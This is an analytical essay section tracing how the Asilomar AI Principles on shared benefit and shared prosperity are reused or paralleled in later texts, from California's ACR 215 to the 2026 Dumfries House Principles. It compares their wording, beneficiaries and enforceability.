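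## Where do the two principles reappear in later governance texts?

OpenAI's promise of "broadly distributed benefits" is similar to Principle 15, but that doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from Asilomar, because people argued about how to share the gains from machines long before 2017. A later text directly reuses the Asilomar AI Principles only if it names them as its source or repeats their wording, and a text that merely expresses a similar idea is a case of parallel wording.

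Repeated wording is good evidence of borrowing only if the wording is unusual. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. About half discussed doing good with AI, but they named many different beneficiaries, including customers, society, "everyone" and the planet. Only a few used the phrase "as many people as possible". Six mentioned solidarity, which mostly meant a stronger safety net for workers and some redistribution of the gains from AI.

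A general wish for AI to benefit people was therefore too common by 2019 to show that a text drew on Asilomar. The wording of Principle 14 is rarer, but a writer could also have found it in the Partnership on AI's first tenet. The wording of Principle 15 is the best evidence of a link to Asilomar, because the tenets contain nothing like it.

### California's resolutions

California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles on 30 August 2018 in ACR 215. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that Assemblyman Kevin Kiley led the effort, dozens of colleagues co-authored the measure, and the Senate passed it unanimously.

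ACR 215 was an Assembly Concurrent Resolution, which California legislators use to put an opinion on record. Both houses vote on a concurrent resolution, but the governor doesn't sign it and it doesn't become law. ACR 215 didn't give state agencies new duties or entitle Californians to any of the prosperity that AI creates. FLI called the measure "legislation", which makes it sound stronger than it was, but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

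Kiley said the endorsement would reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI while making sure that the benefits were "manifold and widespread". The aim of widespread benefits is close to Principle 14. The aim of a competitive edge fits less well with Principle 15, which is meant to benefit everyone, including people in the places California competes with. A more competitive industry might create more wealth to share, but the resolution provided no way of sharing it.

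A second resolution, ACR 96, followed in June 2023. The State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces the whole list, including Principles 14 and 15 word for word, and expresses the legislature's support for it as "guiding values" for AI and related public policy. Its only instruction is for the chief clerk of the Assembly to send copies to the resolution's author.

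The legislature probably never adopted ACR 96. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. But under the state constitution, California's two-year legislative session ended that day, and pending measures lapse at the end of a session. The legislature also normally finishes voting by the end of August. The date therefore probably marks when the resolution failed, and only ACR 215 is good evidence of an official endorsement.

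ACR 96 gives the same signature totals as FLI's page now, so hardly anyone seems to have signed since June 2023. FLI describes the people from outside AI and robotics simply as other signatories, but ACR 96 describes them all as "leaders in government, industry, and academia".

Both resolutions clearly reuse the Asilomar principles directly, but legislators endorsed the list as a whole, as the signatories had, so the resolutions provide little information about Principles 14 and 15 in particular.

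### FLI's own later versions

The Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) names the Asilomar AI Principles and proposes four principles of its own. It dates from March 2023, when the United Nations was collecting ideas for the compact, an agreement on how countries should govern digital technology. One of the four principles, "Shared benefit and prosperity", combines Principles 14 and 15. Under this principle, AI should empower "as many individuals as possible", leave them better off socially and economically, and reduce inequality.

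The added aim of reducing inequality meets Hibbard's objection about enormously rich owners, because small gains for displaced workers would no longer be enough if the gap widened. But FLI dropped "all of humanity", and the improvement in people's condition now applies to the individuals whom AI empowers. People whom the technology never reaches have a weaker claim than under Principle 15.

Unlike the original principles, the merged one came with proposals for action. FLI suggested that the UN publish a list of concrete problems in areas such as health, education and poverty, so that AI companies could choose which to work on. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already did something similar through its AI for Good programme, but FLI wanted challenges for all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It also asked the UN to assess ways of distributing AI's economic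 benefits to developing countries, including the Windfall Clause.

Both proposals rely on voluntary contributions from companies. FLI expected some AI firms to share their profits as a "social dividend", but it gave no estimate of how many would or how much they would pay. The UN would coordinate the work and help direct the money, but would have no power to collect it.

The closest later copy of Principle 15 is in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. A coalition wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January to ratify it, and the institute published it on 4 March. The declaration doesn't cite Asilomar, but its line on sharing has the same title as Principle 15 and reads, "The benefits and economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly."

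Nine consecutive words, from "economic" to "broadly", are identical to the original. Two other Asilomar sentences reappear with small changes. The declaration repeats Principle 16's statement that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", but omits the final phrase about human-chosen objectives. It also repeats Principle 7's statement that it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm, and adds "who is responsible". Coincidence is very unlikely, because three sentences match and the same organisation is behind both lists.

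One of the coalition's two changes to Principle 15 was to add "benefits and", which extends the sharing beyond money to things like better medicine and access to useful software. This partly makes up for the absence of a separate Shared Benefit Principle, but "broadly" is a weaker standard than that principle's "as many people as possible", because sharing can be broad and still leave out people who would be easy to include. The declaration also has a principle on designing AI to "empower, rather than enfeeble" its users, but it concerns AI's effect on each user, not the number of people AI reaches.

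The coalition also removed "to benefit all of humanity", the strictest part of the original. Suppose the United States taxes AI profits and pays every American an equal dividend, while people in other countries lose export work to American software and receive nothing. The US government could argue that it had shared the prosperity broadly, as the declaration asks, but not that it had met Principle 15. It is unclear whether the coalition meant to narrow the principle or only to shorten it, but a largely American campaign has less reason to emphasise people abroad.

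The line also appears in a different section. At Asilomar it was one of the principles on ethics and values, but the declaration puts it under "Avoiding Concentration of Power", just after a rule that AI monopolies "must be avoided". Competition can spread some of the gains without any tax or donation, since companies that compete for customers have to lower their prices. It does much less for people who have lost their wages and can't afford the product even at the lower price. They would still depend on the sentence about sharing, which uses "should" and doesn't specify who has to act.

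Another principle in the same group requires "democratic support" for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society. This partly addresses the objection, based on Berendt's distinction, that the Asilomar list neither settled how to divide the gains nor proposed a way to decide. The declaration still doesn't explain how voters would give or refuse their support.

The declaration's supporters are quite different from the Asilomar signatories. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, lists supporting organizations including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies. The individual endorsers range from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right to Ralph Nader and Susan Rice on the left. Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell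 endorsed both the declaration and the Asilomar principles.

None of the organisations that Hardin names is an AI company, probably because the coalition wants criminal penalties for executives in some cases and a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. FLI gained the support of unions, whose members have a direct interest in Principle 15, but not of the companies that would have to give something up. Even the supporters agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, much as Weld had in 2017.

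FLI also polled Americans on the declaration. The most popular principle, keeping humanity in control of AI, had 83% support, and the next, protecting children, had 77%. If the poll included shared prosperity, that principle had at most 77% support.

All four texts depend heavily on FLI or its complete list. FLI wrote or published two of them, and the other two are resolutions that endorse all 23 principles together. The Windfall Clause report is a partial exception because it quoted Principle 15 on its own, but FLI helped fund it. There is little evidence here that an independent government or company chose either principle for its own sake.

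### Similar aims without the same words

The best-known parallel is the set of AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019 and amended in 2024. FLI's Anthony Aguirre said they overlap heavily with the Asilomar AI Principles. The OECD principles share the aim of spreading AI's benefits, calling for AI to support inclusive growth and well-being, partly by reducing "economic, social, gender and other inequalities", but they don't repeat the wording of Principle 14 or 15. Both groups could have drawn on ideas that were already common.

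The OECD gives clearer instructions than Asilomar did. It addresses the organisations and people who develop and use AI, and separately recommends that governments train workers and support those who lose their jobs. These recommendations aren't legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that accept them to do their best to carry them out. Governments can therefore question each other about what they have done for displaced workers, which is more pressure than anyone faces for signing the Asilomar list.

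The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, is closest to the two principles in its opening sentence, which says that the promise of AI is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Principle 15 also names humanity as the beneficiary. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, as did the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

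Most of what follows is about access, which fits Principle 14 more closely. The governments at the AI Impact Summit wanted AI resources to be more affordable, so every country could develop and use AI "for the benefit of their citizens". They also supported sharing successful applications between countries and teaching people new skills. These measures could help a country with few computers or engineers. But none of them would move profits from the countries where AI companies earn them, so a country could gain access to AI and still send most of the resulting income abroad.

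The declaration also commits governments to very little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the countries mostly "take note of" or "recognize" the projects. So many countries probably endorsed it more easily because none had to pay for anything or change a law.

In September, the Group of Twenty (G20) major economies used narrower language in *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). The compact ends with the hope that prioritising "the prosperity of all our workers" will help to ensure that AI's benefits are "widely shared". It aims to do this through training, education and wider hiring opportunities, all "on a voluntary basis".

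The published text has a blank for the name of whoever is making the pledge. It looks like a form for individual participants to complete, and phrases such as "our workers" and "expand hiring opportunities" would suit a company as well as a government. Who benefits depends heavily on who makes the pledge. "All our workers" could mean 10,000 people if the pledge comes from a company with that many employees, or a national workforce if it comes from a government, but still not children, pensioners or people in other countries.

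The G20 text takes the same approach as Banavar and Rossi, who read Principle 15 mainly in terms of opportunity and retraining. It says that AI "may contribute to evolving labor demands", a mild way to describe possible job losses, and offers nothing to people who retrain and still can't find work.

### Benefits and burdens at Dumfries House

In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, to discuss whether they could agree on principles for AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

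The eighth of the ten principles says, "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly." It shares no distinctive wording with Principle 14 or 15, and Ditchley didn't name Asilomar as a source. Demis Hassabis signed the Asilomar list and attended the September meeting, but that shows only that he knew both texts.

The new element is "burdens". *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these include AI's use of energy, water and land. *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the principles also warn that building infrastructure without involving local communities may not be sustainable. Suppose a data centre raises electricity bills by $200 a year for each of 20,000 nearby households, a total of $4 million. Under Principle 15, the company could answer that AI will make those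 households richer overall. Under the principle it agreed to at Dumfries House, the $4 million is a separate issue, and residents could ask why they should pay it when most of the system's users live elsewhere.

"Fairly" also differs from "broadly", because a fair distribution gives people what they are due rather than just reaching many of them. That might mean larger shares for those who bear more of the burdens. Fairness is a better standard for cases like the data centre, but it is no easier to apply unless people agree on what it requires. A company, for example, might think it fair that those who took the financial risk keep most of the profits.

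The final two principles deal with fulfilling work and with education for young and disadvantaged people. Faisal reported that the drafters wanted to protect the entry-level jobs in which young people start their careers. This aim is more concrete than "empower" in Principle 14, and it could discourage a company from automating junior work first, although such work is often the easiest to automate.

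It is unclear how far the companies committed themselves. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reported that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had agreed to the principles. But according to Faisal there is no list of signatories, and Ditchley described the companies' staff as contributors. George Osborne of OpenAI said that his company welcomed the text. The names of those who signed the Asilomar principles are public, but a critic who accuses a company of breaking the Dumfries House Principles would first have to show that it had accepted them.

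Ditchley said the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system. Hassabis praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported. Russell also welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happens, according to Thesis9.

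Any binding agreement would have to come from governments. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the summit in Manchester, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). He says he is concerned that AI could escape human control. Such an agreement might not change how AI's benefits are distributed.

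| Text | Date | Who should benefit | Who must act | Mechanism | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR 215 | August 2018 | As in the Asilomar list | Nobody named | None | No |
| ACR 96 | Introduced June 2023 | As in the Asilomar list | Nobody named | None | No, and probably never adopted |
| FLI's UN submission | March 2023 | "As many individuals as possible" | AI companies and the UN | Work on UN goals and voluntary profit-sharing | No |
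| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | Not specified | Nobody named for the sharing | Rules against monopolies and bailouts | No, but it calls for binding rules |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, amended 2024 | People and the planet | Developers, users and governments | Training and support for displaced workers | No |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Humanity | Governments | Cheaper access, shared tools and training | No |
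| G20 AI Prosperity Compact | September 2026 | "All our workers" | Whoever makes the pledge | Training and hiring | No |
| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | Not specified | Companies and governments | Shared values for judging decisions | No |

Both the heads of AI laboratories and some of the researchers most worried about the laboratories' work supported the Asilomar list. By 2026 the two groups were largely backing different texts. FLI's coalition wanted enforceable limits on AI companies, and no AI company was among its named supporters. The companies helped to write the Dumfries House Principles, which contain no means of enforcement.
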